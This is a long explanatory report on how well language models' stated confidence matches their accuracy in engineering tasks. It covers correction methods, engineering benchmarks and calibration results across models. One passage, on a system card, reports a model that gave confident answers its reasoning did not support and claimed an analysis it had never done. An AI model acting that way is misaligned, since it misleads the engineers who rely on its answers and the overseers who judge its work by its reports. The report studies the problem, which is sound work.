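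Unusual conditions raise a similar problem. Kalai and colleagues note that models often go wrong on questions unlike their training text, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Something similar might explain why the model that Liu and colleagues tested did badly when a load stood directly above a support, a case textbooks may rarely include because the answer is so obvious. On a real project, the unusual feature could be a deep excavation beside the foundation. If the rest of the question resembles ordinary foundation problems, the model's confidence may reflect those problems rather than the unusual one.

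An office could measure some of this instead of inferring it. It could choose 50 clauses whose values changed in the latest edition and 50 similar clauses that stayed the same, then ask the model about all of them. If the model was much less accurate on the changed clauses but about equally confident, the office would have measured overconfidence caused by the superseded edition.

### Correcting confidence with marked answers

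The easiest correction would be to show a model how its past attempts turned out. Barkan and colleagues tried this by offering models nine paid coding jobs, which they could accept or decline. A success earned one dollar and a failure cost one, and the researchers chose jobs so that each model could do about half of them. The models saw the results of the jobs they accepted. Some, including the Claude Sonnet models, became less overconfident and declined more jobs, but every model still predicted success more than half the time.

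A more dependable approach is to leave the model alone and correct its figures using answers that the office has already marked. Temperature scaling does this with a single number, T:

c′ = c^(1/T) / (c^(1/T) + (1 − c)^(1/T))

Here c is the original confidence and c′ is the corrected one. A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away from it. The office chooses the T that gives the lowest average −ln penalty on the marked answers.

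The model that gave 95%, 80% or 60% confidence to 100 answers was right 85%, 70% and 60% of the time at those levels. The best temperature, T, is about 1.7, which changes its confidence levels to 85%, 69% and 56%. On those answers, the expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.09 to less than 0.01. The office should then test the correction on answers it did not use to choose T.

Temperature scaling can't lower a confidence of 100%, because the formula returns 100% whatever T is. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini, a 2024 model, gave a raw confidence of 100% on 45.7% of MMLU questions. The study used a different correction, which transforms the raw scores before fitting. Afterwards the average ECE was below 5% on most benchmarks and 7.4% on the worst, a set of medical exam questions. Even so, a correction based only on the confidence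 figure must give all the answers at 100% the same new figure, so it can't help an engineer choose which of them to check.

Isotonic regression can correct a stated 100%. It replaces each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, provided that accuracy never falls as confidence rises. For the three-level model it gives 85%, 70% and 60%. If accuracy does fall as confidence rises, the method merges the levels involved. For example, if 46 of 50 answers at 82% confidence were right and only 44 of 50 at 98%, all 100 answers would get 90%. The misleading ranking would be gone, but the corrected confidence could no longer show which of those answers were more likely to be right.

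Because of this flexibility, isotonic regression needs more marked answers. In the three-level example, the 60% level is based on only ten. Temperature scaling uses all 100 answers to choose one number, so it is usually the safer choice for a small office, provided the model rarely states 100%.

*Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the base model to correct the finished model's confidence without retraining it. The paper also warns that better calibration may make people trust answers that are still wrong. Neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression can move a wrong answer below a right one that started with lower confidence. If a correction lowers the confidence in the beam answer of 30 kNm from 90% to 80%, the answer is as unsafe as before, and the engineer may trust the new figure more because it is calibrated.

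### Rewards that include a proper scoring rule

Developers can also train a model to state better figures in the first place. One way is to subtract the squared error of its confidence from the reward for a right answer:

R = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. If the model wrongly answers 30 kNm with 90% confidence, its reward is −0.81. With 10% confidence, it would be −0.01. The right answer, 45 kNm, would get a reward of 0.99 at 90% confidence. If the model's chance of being right is p, stating a confidence of p maximizes its expected reward, which is then p². The model therefore gets more reward by being right more often and by stating its confidence accurately.

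This incentive weakens if training also rewards confident wording. Suppose human raters' preferences add a bonus of b × c to the reward. The reward is then highest when the model states a confidence of p + b/2, up to a limit of 100%. A bonus of 0.2 for complete confidence would inflate stated confidence by ten percentage points, even though the reward still includes a proper score. Developers would need to check the effect of all the rewards together.

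The Mistral comparison indirectly supports this kind of training, since the two versions trained only with a proper scoring rule were better calibrated. Zhang and colleagues tested a related idea on a small probe that reads a model's activations. They left the language model unchanged and used a squared-error penalty to train the probe to match the accuracy of groups of answers with similar confidence. For Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the ECE after a user's challenge was 2.3%, compared with 26.4% for confidence computed from token probabilities. However, the overall Brier score improved only from 0.22 to 0.20, and always stating 50% would score 0.25, so the probe's confidence was still not very informative about individual answers.

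### Using a correction on a different kind of project

A correction can fail on new work even when the model hasn't changed, because the mix of questions may be different. For example, a model might give 90% confidence to every answer but be right on 97.5% of mechanics questions and 60% of annex questions. In an office where 80% of the questions are about mechanics and the rest are about annexes, its overall accuracy is 90%, so a correction fitted there would leave its confidence unchanged. In an office where those proportions are reversed, its accuracy is 0.2 × 97.5% + 0.8 × 60%, or 67.5%, so the same 90% confidence is 22.5 percentage points too high.

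A change in accuracy at a given confidence level causes similar problems. Suppose an office finds that answers given with 95% confidence are right 85% of the time on new buildings, and corrects the figure to 85%. It then starts work on old buildings, where such answers are right only 60% of the time, so the corrected figure is 25 points too high. On routine work where 98% of such answers are right, it would be 13 points too low, and engineers would spend time on unnecessary checks.

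Desai and Durrett (2020) noticed this difficulty in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*. They found that temperature scaling reduced calibration error when the test questions resembled the training data, but for unfamiliar data they turned to label smoothing, which trains a model to be less certain. A similar failure can occur within a single task. When Lin and colleagues applied one correction to all of an agent's steps, its overconfidence at the late steps hardly changed. Training with a better reward might not avoid the problem either, because a model that learns to state its confidence on maths and trivia may not do the same on questions about annexes.

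If the mix of questions is all that has changed, an office can use its existing results to fit a separate correction for each subject. This model's confidence figure then becomes 97.5% for mechanics and 60% for annexes, whatever the mix. The correction for annexes stops working when a new edition of the annex comes out, because the 60% came from questions about the old one. The office then has to mark a fresh set of answers against the new edition.

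## What tests on engineering tasks have found

Six recent published tests of language models on engineering questions cover water engineering, car hazards, fire safety codes, reactor operation, design tasks and general engineering knowledge. All six measured how well the models answered. Only the water engineering test also had models state how confident they were, and it did so for only two of its sixteen models.

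### Accuracy in water engineering

Hu and colleagues published the water engineering test, Hydro-SE Bench, in December 2025. It has 4,000 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, on subjects from flood forecasting to dam construction. Experts wrote or collected about 1,600 of them. Language models drafted the rest from textbooks, standards and other documents, and at least three experts reviewed each question. More than one option can be right on 1,300 of the questions.

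Ten large commercial models scored between 73.6% and 79.6%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp came first and GPT-5 fifth. Chinese companies made the top four models, and the language of the questions may partly explain their lead. Six smaller open models scored between 40.8% and 67.9%.

| Subject | Ten large models, average accuracy | Six small models, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Power systems | 83% | 62% |
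| Meteorology | 79% | 62% |
| Hydraulics and river dynamics | 79% | 56% |
| Hydrology and water resources | 79% | 58% |
| Geotechnical engineering | 75% | 53% |
| Hydraulic structures and equipment | 72% | 54% |
| Engineering safety and management | 71% | 59% |
| Industry standards | 70% | 61% |
| Background knowledge | 70% | 53% |

The large models scored 23 points higher than the small ones on hydraulics and river dynamics, but only nine points higher on industry standards. A larger model can solve more physics problems by reasoning, but it can't work out what a standard requires if it never learned the clause. On standards, the small GLM-4-32B beat GLM-4.5, a larger model from the same company, by 69% to 64%. The large models' scores also varied most in this subject, from 64% to 78%.

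Hu and colleagues suggest that models do badly on standards partly because standards change often. This is weak evidence that models give superseded values, because the researchers didn't compare clauses that had changed with clauses that hadn't.

The questions fall into three categories: basic knowledge, engineering applications, and reasoning and calculation. All ten large models did worst on applications, where they averaged 73%, compared with 79% on basic knowledge and 78% on reasoning and calculation. Application questions are the closest of the three to the recommendations an engineer would act on. They include choosing how to manage sediment in a silty reservoir and working out why a turbine failed.

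### How two models rated their own answers

For the confidence test, Hu and colleagues chose the most accurate model in each size group, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GLM-4-32B. They showed each model a question with the answer it had chosen and asked for a confidence score from 1 to 5. In the prompt, they called it "the given answer" without saying whose it was. Models tend to be more confident in an answer that appears as their own earlier reply, but that bias probably had little effect here.

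GLM-4-32B gave the top score to 81.4% of its answers, and 74.4% of those were right. Of the answers it scored 4, only 34.8% were right. A 4 from this model is therefore a strong warning that the answer is likely to be wrong, but the model rarely gave one.

The model gave its top confidence score to about 3,260 of the 4,000 answers, and about 830 of those were wrong. Its overall accuracy was 67.9%, so it made about 1,280 errors in all. If the accuracy and confidence tests used the same answers, roughly 65% of its errors received the top score.

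If an office had fully checked every answer that scored below 5, it would have found about 450 errors in about 740 answers, compared with about 240 in the same number of answers picked at random. But 830 errors would have remained among the unchecked answers, and the scores could not have distinguished them from the 2,420 right answers. If all the scores below 5 count as one level, the AUROC is about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

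DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did better. It gave the top confidence score to 71.2% of its answers, although it was right more often than GLM-4-32B. Its accuracy rose steadily from answers scored 3 to answers scored 5, where it was only slightly overconfident, and it was underconfident at the lowest scores. Its average score was 4.64 for right answers and 4.15 for wrong ones.

That is still a small difference for an engineer to rely on. For the model's roughly 820 wrong answers to average 4.15, at least 15% of them, or about 120, must have had the top score of five. The real number is probably much higher, because the model also gave some scores well below 4.

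Hu and colleagues compared the models' confidence scores, from 1 to 5, with a line of perfect calibration. But they told the models only that 5 was the highest confidence and 1 the lowest, so the scores had no defined probabilities. A 5 from GLM-4-32B was overconfident by about 25 percentage points if it meant near certainty, but not overconfident if it meant "probably right". The number of wrong answers rated 5 is the same under either reading. An office could also use answers already marked right or wrong to convert the scores to percentages, so that a 5 from GLM-4-32B would become 74% and a 4 would become 35%.

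The multiple-choice format is a more serious limit. If a model calculates a flow and the result isn't among the options, that is evidence of an error, but an engineer's question comes with no such list. Hu and colleagues also didn't report the scores by subject, so although models were less accurate on industry standards, it is unclear whether they were also less confident there. A comparison of two models, both now old, can't show whether size, training or something else made DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp better calibrated.

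### Car hazards rated too low

The direction of an error matters a great deal in hazard rating, because a hazard rated too low may get no protection.

Carmakers rate hazards under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles. Engineers judge how often a situation arises (exposure), how badly it could hurt people (severity), and how easily a driver or bystander could avoid the harm (controllability). A lookup table turns the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with D the most demanding. The lowest-risk cases get the rating QM, for "quality management", and need only ordinary quality control.

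For *SAFARI* (2026), Wu, Wang and colleagues collected 3,000 such cases from real car projects. All concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't, but the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. Certified safety engineers had rated the cases, and two reviewers agreed on about 90% of the ratings before a third settled the rest. The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 cases, giving them three worked examples each time.

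They scored the safety levels mainly by macro-F1. For one level, F1 combines precision P, the share of cases the model put at that level that belong there, with recall R, the share of cases belonging there that it found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the levels, so a rare level counts as much as a common one. If 80 of 100 cases are QM and the rest are spread over A, B and C, a system that rates everything QM has an accuracy of 80%. Its F1 is 0.89 for QM and zero for the other three levels, so its macro-F1 is 0.22.

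GPT-5.5 had the best macro-F1 in the test, 0.261, and got 41.5% of the levels right. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules as a baseline. For controllability, the rules used only whether the car had a driver and whether the other road user was within a safe distance. The baseline's macro-F1 for safety levels was 0.171, higher than that of five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, it did better than 13 of them.

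The models' written descriptions of the hazards were uneven too. With the worked examples alone, every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for identifying the people at risk, but none scored above about 0.20 for matching the engineers' account of how the accident would happen. Models often left out details such as a slope or a slippery road. Some of the low marks may be unfair, because in one published example the engineers' account mentions a downhill road but the summary of the scenario does not.

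Wu and colleagues then asked the models to write out their reasoning step by step before giving ratings. This made the most dangerous kind of error, rating an A, B or C case as QM, more common. Across the nine models, the share of these cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For level C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Accuracy often moved the other way, rising for at least six of the nine models. Qwen3.5-122B went from 23.7% to 53.3%, the highest accuracy in the test. This is probably because the cases are skewed towards QM, so a model that answers QM more often gets more cases right while missing more real hazards. An office that compared the two prompts by accuracy alone could therefore have chosen the more dangerous one. Macro-F1, by contrast, fell for seven of the nine models.

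The model was also sometimes too cautious. In one case, a car is slowing from 40 km/h at a junction while a vulnerable road user crosses 33 m ahead, about three seconds away at that speed. The engineers judged that the driver could easily avoid a collision and rated the case B. The model agreed about exposure and severity but judged the situation very hard to control, which raised the rating to D. A carmaker that relied on the model's rating would spend money on unnecessary safeguards.

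Wu and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results don't show whether the models were less sure about the hazards they rated QM than about the rest. If they were less sure, a confidence threshold might have sent many of those hazards to an engineer.

### A regulator's pass mark

Candidates for a reactor operator's licence in the United States took the Generic Fundamentals Examination until the regulator discontinued it in 2022. The exam had 50 multiple-choice questions on reactor physics, plant components and thermodynamics, and the pass mark was 80%, with no rounding up. In *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026) gave 14 past exams to Gemma 4 31B, an open model. They chose a model that runs on a single workstation because nuclear plants often can't send their data to an outside company.

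As released, the model got 51.9% of the questions right and passed none of the 14 exam papers. The researchers then trained it on about 3,600 worked answers to other exam questions and let it look up passages in government handbooks. The best version got 79.8% right and passed eight papers. The exam does not cover emergency procedures or the rules of a particular plant.

Accuracy improved only on questions without a diagram, where it rose from 47% to 83%. On questions with a diagram, it fell slightly, from 71% to 68%. The new model was therefore weaker on diagram questions, which had been the original model's strength. If a utility had fitted a confidence correction to the original model, it would probably have been wrong for the new one on both kinds of question.

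The best version did especially badly on one test paper from 2015, scoring 68%, which was 11 points below its average for that reactor type. The original model scored only about four points below its own average. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the extra training probably did not cover some of the paper's topics. They add that a model in use would not show lower confidence on topics its training had missed.

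That may well be true, but they did not measure confidence. They acknowledge that their test doesn't capture calibration and name it as a next step. They had the model's weights, so they could have tried to measure confidence by training a probe on the model's internal activations, using questions with known answers.

### Answers without an answer key

Engineers usually ask open questions rather than multiple-choice ones. Qiu and colleagues used both multiple-choice and open questions to test knowledge of the Hong Kong fire code. In its reasoning mode, Gemini 3 chose the right option 89% of the time, but experts gave its open answers an average of 64 out of 100 for accuracy. The size of the gap means little because the second score is not a share of right answers, but the experts did find major problems in most of the open answers.

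The gap between models was also smaller on the open-ended questions. GPT-4.1 led Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, by five points on multiple choice, but on the open-ended questions they scored 57.6 and 57.4 for accuracy.

The experts marking the open answers disagreed so strongly on 32 of the 100 questions that the researchers left those questions out. On the rest, a standard measure of agreement was about 0.54, where 1 is perfect. Qiu and colleagues note that even the city's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. Some experts also marked more harshly because they knew an AI had written the answers.

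This matters for any future calibration test, because marking errors can make a model's confidence look wrong. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time when it states 95% confidence, but the markers give the wrong verdict on one answer in ten. The model will appear to be right 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time, and so look nine percentage points overconfident. Leaving out the disputed questions reduces this problem, but then the office will have no calibration result for the disputed provisions it meets in its own work.

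Qiu and colleagues tested four software measures that compare an answer's wording with a reference answer. None of them correlated significantly with the experts' marks for accuracy, so such software cannot replace expert marking.

Language models can also do the marking. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, which has 57,750 questions across nine fields, from civil engineering to fire science. GPT-5 Mini wrote both the questions and the reference answers. Seven models answered a sample of more than 5,000 questions, and three other models marked the answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 averaged 4.48, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 4.31, and the weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 2.96. All seven did worst on design questions.

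These marks look very generous compared with those the fire experts gave. Only 0.1% of GPT-5's answers scored 2 or less. The two tests used different questions and mostly different models, but nobody with engineering experience had checked ERI's reference answers.

Naser and colleagues estimate that at most 1.7% of the reference answers are wrong. They counted the questions on which strong models scored badly, reasoning that if a reference answer were wrong, the strongest models would give the right one and the markers would penalise them for it. This method works only if the strong models don't make the same mistake as the reference answer. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 come from the same company, as does one of the three markers, and models from different companies also make many of the same errors, so the true share could be higher than 1.7%. The researchers plan to have experts check a sample.

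The markers also differed in strictness. The harshest gave 0.41 points less than the average and the most lenient 0.29 points more. This hardly affected the ranking of the models, because all three marked every model. It would affect a calibration test much more, because someone would have to decide whether an answer that scores 4 counts as right, and the share of answers counted as right would depend on the marker.

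Simulation, where possible, avoids most of these arguments. In *Toward Engineering AGI*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models and settings on EngDesign, a benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including structures, control systems and circuits. For each task, a program runs or checks the finished design to determine whether it meets every requirement. The best model, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time. No model passed any task in analogue circuit design.

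Those models are now old, so the kinds of failure are more useful than the pass rates. The researchers examined the failed designs of three models and found that most errors were missing domain knowledge or broken constraints, while 9% or less were arithmetic mistakes. Checking a model's sums, as the colleague did with the archive floor, would have caught few of these failures.

Feedback helped the models a great deal. On a subset of 71 tasks, Guo and colleagues gave the models their simulation results and let them try again. After ten rounds, o3 passed almost 60%. An office with a reliable simulation could also give a model its results, but this only helps with requirements that the simulation checks.

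Guo and colleagues measured consistency but didn't report confidence. They ran each task three times and divided the number of tasks a model passed every time by the number it passed at least once. For o3 the figure was 61%. An office can't use this as a confidence score, because calculating it requires knowing which designs passed. It also leaves out every task that a model failed all three times, so it doesn't measure repeated errors, which are the hardest for an office to notice.

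### How rarely tests measure confidence

| Test | What the models did | What decided the score | Best result | Confidence measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, water engineering | 4,000 multiple-choice questions | Answer key | 79.6% right | Yes, for 2 of 16 models |
| Wu and colleagues, car hazards | 1,000 hazard ratings | Engineers' ratings | Macro-F1 of 0.261 | No |
| Qiu and colleagues, fire code | 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions | Answer key and experts | 90% right; 66 out of 100 | No |
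| Hwang and colleagues, reactor operation | 14 exam papers | Answer key | 8 papers passed | No |
| Guo and colleagues, design | 101 design tasks | Simulations and checking programs | 34.4% passed | No, only consistency |
| Naser and colleagues, general engineering | Over 5,000 questions | Three language models | 4.48 out of 5 | No |

Together, the six tests report dozens of sets of results on how well models performed, but only two on confidence. Other tests may have measured confidence, but these six cover a wide range of engineering work and tell an engineer almost nothing about when to believe a model that sounds sure.

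Measuring calibration would have added too little work to explain why these studies left it out. Hu and colleagues' prompt asked for a single digit, but some of the models used about 4,000 tokens per question to find it, so a confidence figure would have added little. Qiu and colleagues told their models to reply in a fixed format with one field for the answer and one for the reason, and a third field for confidence would have added a few tokens. Guo and colleagues' programs already return a pass or a fail for every design, so the researchers could have measured calibration with no extra marking if the models had also stated how likely each design was to pass.

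Results from outside engineering can't substitute for tests on engineering tasks. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of three models on PopQA, a set of general knowledge questions, many about obscure facts. With the same prompt and questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.10 for GPT-5 mini, 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.45 for a small Llama model. The error varied so much between models that an engineer can't treat any of these figures as typical for another model and another subject.

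The tests also leave out newer models. *SAFARI* covers the most recent models of the six tests, but none of the six includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which Hamdi and colleagues used to write and test finite element code. Newer models probably get more of these questions right, but that wouldn't show whether they give the top confidence score to fewer of their remaining errors.

An office could test whether a 5 from a new model deserves more trust than a 5 from its old one, at least in water engineering, because Hu and colleagues have released their questions. They found that a random 30% of the questions, or 1,200, was enough for a fairly stable estimate of accuracy. If the new model gave the top score of 5 as often as GLM-4-32B did, about 980 of those answers would be rated 5 and 220 would be rated lower, which is enough to compare the two models.

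## The case for reporting calibration separately from accuracy

Most of the engineering tests left confidence out, and the reports that developers publish with new models usually leave it out too. The case for including it is a short argument:

1. Engineers make decisions on single answers.
2. Accuracy is an average over many answers.
3. A model's confidence often decides which answers get a proper check.
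4. A model's accuracy doesn't determine how good its confidence figures are.
5. A test of whether a model is safe to use should therefore report both.

Calibration is worth reporting separately because a model can give a confidence figure with each answer, and a calibration test shows how literally an engineer can take that figure. The fact that engineers act on single answers, while accuracy is an average, isn't a sufficient reason on its own. An engineer using an accurate, well-calibrated model still doesn't know whether a particular answer, such as the load for an archive, is right.

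Reporting calibration separately helps only if the figures affect what someone does. In the office that took 1,000 recommendations from a model, engineers used the model's confidence to choose between full and light checks. At the same accuracy, either 22 or 64 errors escaped, depending on how reliable that confidence was. Offices without such a rule are affected too, because people tend to trust confident wording. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that when several models work in a chain, confidence can also determine whether the system acts, asks the user or stops, so an overconfident mistake in one step carries over into the next.

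It is harder to say whether a model's accuracy determines how well calibrated it is. In principle, two models could both be right 90% of the time and express very different confidence in their answers. In real models, though, whatever improves accuracy might also improve calibration. If it always did, reporting accuracy alone would be enough.

### What developers publish

In a September 2026 position paper, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argued for reporting calibration separately from accuracy for language models in general. They argue that methods for measuring calibration already exist and that the problem is getting researchers outside a small specialism to use them.

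Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for recent releases in nine model families: GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. The developers gave results for dozens of capability and safety tests, but none gave a calibration result. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 had included one, but reports on later releases did not. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

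Several of those models are no longer current, but Anthropic's more recent system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes an automated review of about 1.5 million training episodes. The clearest worrying pattern was that the model gave confident final answers its own reasoning couldn't support. In one episode, the model guessed B in its private reasoning about a puzzle that involved folding a flat net into a cube. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, though it had never done that analysis.

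The same card reports that Opus 5 scored close to the maximum on a test called "Overconfidence". In the test, a teammate gives the model a faulty command for an unfamiliar program and asks for something similar, and the model should read the documentation before running anything. This is a useful habit to test, but the test doesn't compare confidence with accuracy. Someone who read only that result would think the problem was nearly solved, even though people who tried the model before release complained that it made overconfident claims and later withdrew them.

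Anthropic also had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, review a draft of the card's alignment section. The review concluded that the draft understated internal measurements of how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. Anthropic revised the section and said it planned to develop new measures of overconfidence. Less than six weeks later, it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. The honesty section of that card includes no test of overconfidence and no calibration result.

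Both cards report more than accuracy. They use AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on 41 topics that the model must answer from memory, and count each response as right, wrong or declined. The net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

An engineer asking about floor loads needs a score that penalizes wrong answers more heavily, which can reverse the result. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's accuracy was 11% higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 6% higher. If both figures are percentage points, Opus 5's net score, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is five points higher per 100 questions. If each wrong answer deducted three points, its score would be seven points lower than Opus 4.8's. Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and had a slightly lower net score,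 within the margin of error, so it added roughly as many wrong answers as right ones. These results show when the models decline to answer, but not how far to trust the answers they give.

The card for Mythos 5.2, the newest of these models, does use the word "calibrated". In a passage quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it describes the model as "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" after an exercise with biologists, because the model overestimated how original small variations on existing work were. This judgement concerns the model's taste in research ideas and would not help anyone interpret a stated confidence of 90%. All three cards come from one company, so they can't show whether other developers have changed their practice.

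### What a calibration column would need

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every benchmark result to include a calibration score and every major leaderboard to have a column for it. They also want reviewers to treat a missing score as a methodological flaw, like leaving out basic training settings. Hu and colleagues call for the same practice in water engineering.

Measuring calibration requires a confidence figure and a verdict of right or wrong for each question. Most benchmarks already supply the verdict. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say that most also supply the confidence figure, but researchers usually have to ask the model for it or extract it from token probabilities. This is still inexpensive, since ConfidenceBench, a calibration test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, took about 9,000 requests to commercial models in total.

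There is also a precedent in HELM, an earlier suite of benchmarks that, according to *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), explicitly included calibration. The paper notes that researchers still rarely report calibration together with related measures for the same models and questions. It tested 15 small open models on five benchmarks, with five versions of the prompt, and found that conclusions about reliability can depend on how researchers run the evaluation. To interpret a calibration figure, readers would therefore need to know how the researchers asked for confidence, and whether the figure came from the model's words or its token probabilities.

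A test that reports calibration also has to report how well the model's confidence ranks its correct answers above its wrong ones. A model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it can't flag any errors because it gives every answer the same confidence.

The choice of measures matters more once the scores are public. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that training improves what developers measure, and that calibration will keep getting worse as long as nobody measures it. By the same reasoning, a developer judged only on expected calibration error (ECE) could improve its score by moving every confidence figure towards the model's average accuracy. The figures would then be less useful to engineers deciding what to check.

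The proposal also covers only questions with a clear right answer. For open questions, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense say researchers still have to work out what counts as the model's confidence and as a correct answer. This is a large gap for engineering, where most questions are open. Even fire experts disagreed on about a third of the answers they marked.

### Accuracy and confidence in 15 models

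ConfidenceBench is the most direct evidence on whether accurate models also give good confidence figures. In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published results for 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each model answered 200 multiple-choice questions three times and gave a probability from 0 to 100 percent that its answer was right. The questions were new and private, so the models could not have seen them in training.

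A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter were calculations in which one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. The rest asked for exact words from well-known books, or for facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of one kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

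The researchers conclude that accuracy and calibration "diverge substantially". The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and five of the 15 models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875. That is the expected score of someone who picks one of four options at random and always states 25% confidence (0.25 × 0.75).

Both findings are weaker than they sound. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model, at 82.7%, and tied with Claude Opus 4.6 for the best Brier score, at 0.103. Opus 4.6 comes first only if the scores are taken to more decimal places, and both models' scores varied from run to run by more than the gap between them.

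The random baseline is misleading because the Brier score mixes accuracy with calibration. A model that is right 67% of the time and always says so is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.67 × 0.33, or about 0.22. That is "worse than random", although the model gets more than twice as many answers right as a random guesser. A fairer comparison is with the score each model would get by always stating its own overall accuracy:

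| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
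| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.239 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The last five rows show the models that did worse than 0.1875. Two of them, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, beat the fairer baseline, so their confidence figures carried some useful information. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 came close to it. Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, and it was also the least accurate model in the test, so it is a poor example of a model doing well on one measure and badly on the other.

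The volunteer is a better one. This person had internet access and one minute per question, and was 12 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had almost the same Brier score because their confidence was better. Anyone who saw only the two Brier scores would think they had performed equally well in every way. (It was one person on one day, so the result says little about people in general.)

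The best evidence in ConfidenceBench comes from pairs of models with similar accuracy but different calibration. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 69.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 69.0%, but their ECEs were 0.198 and 0.096. Because their accuracy was almost the same, the gap between their Brier scores (0.213 and 0.145) comes almost entirely from their confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting were both right about 75% of the time, with ECEs of 0.141 and 0.078. An accuracy table would show no meaningful difference within either pair.

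Across all 15 models, though, ranking by accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking by Brier score, with a rank correlation of about 0.91. For ECE the correlation is about 0.81. Accuracy doesn't determine the quality of a model's confidence, but the two usually improve together, so "diverge substantially" overstates the result.

Some of that agreement comes from the measures themselves. A model that states 100% confidence in every answer has an ECE and a Brier score equal to its error rate. If its accuracy rises from 70% to 95%, both fall from 0.30 to 0.05, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows that this kind of effect distorts comparisons between real models. Once the researchers controlled for accuracy, many reported calibration advantages became much smaller, and models that had looked better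 calibrated often no longer did.

That study compared small models with large ones, and models that reason before answering with models that don't. ConfidenceBench makes similar comparisons, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that size and reasoning both improve calibration. Their evidence on reasoning is weak. GPT-5's ECE was 0.078 at the low reasoning setting, 0.067 at the standard one and 0.076 at the high one, differences no larger than the variation between runs.

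Refusals may also have made some models look better calibrated than they are, because the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated on average. GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer 18.7% of the time. Most refusals were on the book questions, often because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text. Excluding refusals would also have favoured models that refuse often, because their hardest questions would not have counted. An office running its own test should therefore publish the refusal rate separately.

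### Rising accuracy

A reasonable objection to reporting calibration separately is that more accurate models make fewer errors for confidence to flag. Suppose the office's new model is wrong on only 20 of 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, and everything else stays the same. About four errors go undetected if the model's confidence is low on most of its errors, and about 13 if its confidence is inflated, compared with 22 and 64 for the old model.

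| | Confidence low on most errors | Inflated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate | 22 errors escape | 64 errors escape |
| 98% accurate | 4 errors escape | 13 errors escape |

The new model is overconfident but more accurate, and it is safer than the well-calibrated old model. An office that had to choose between them should take the new one, and a calibration score that led it to choose the old one would be harmful. A test report should include calibration alongside accuracy, not as a replacement for it.

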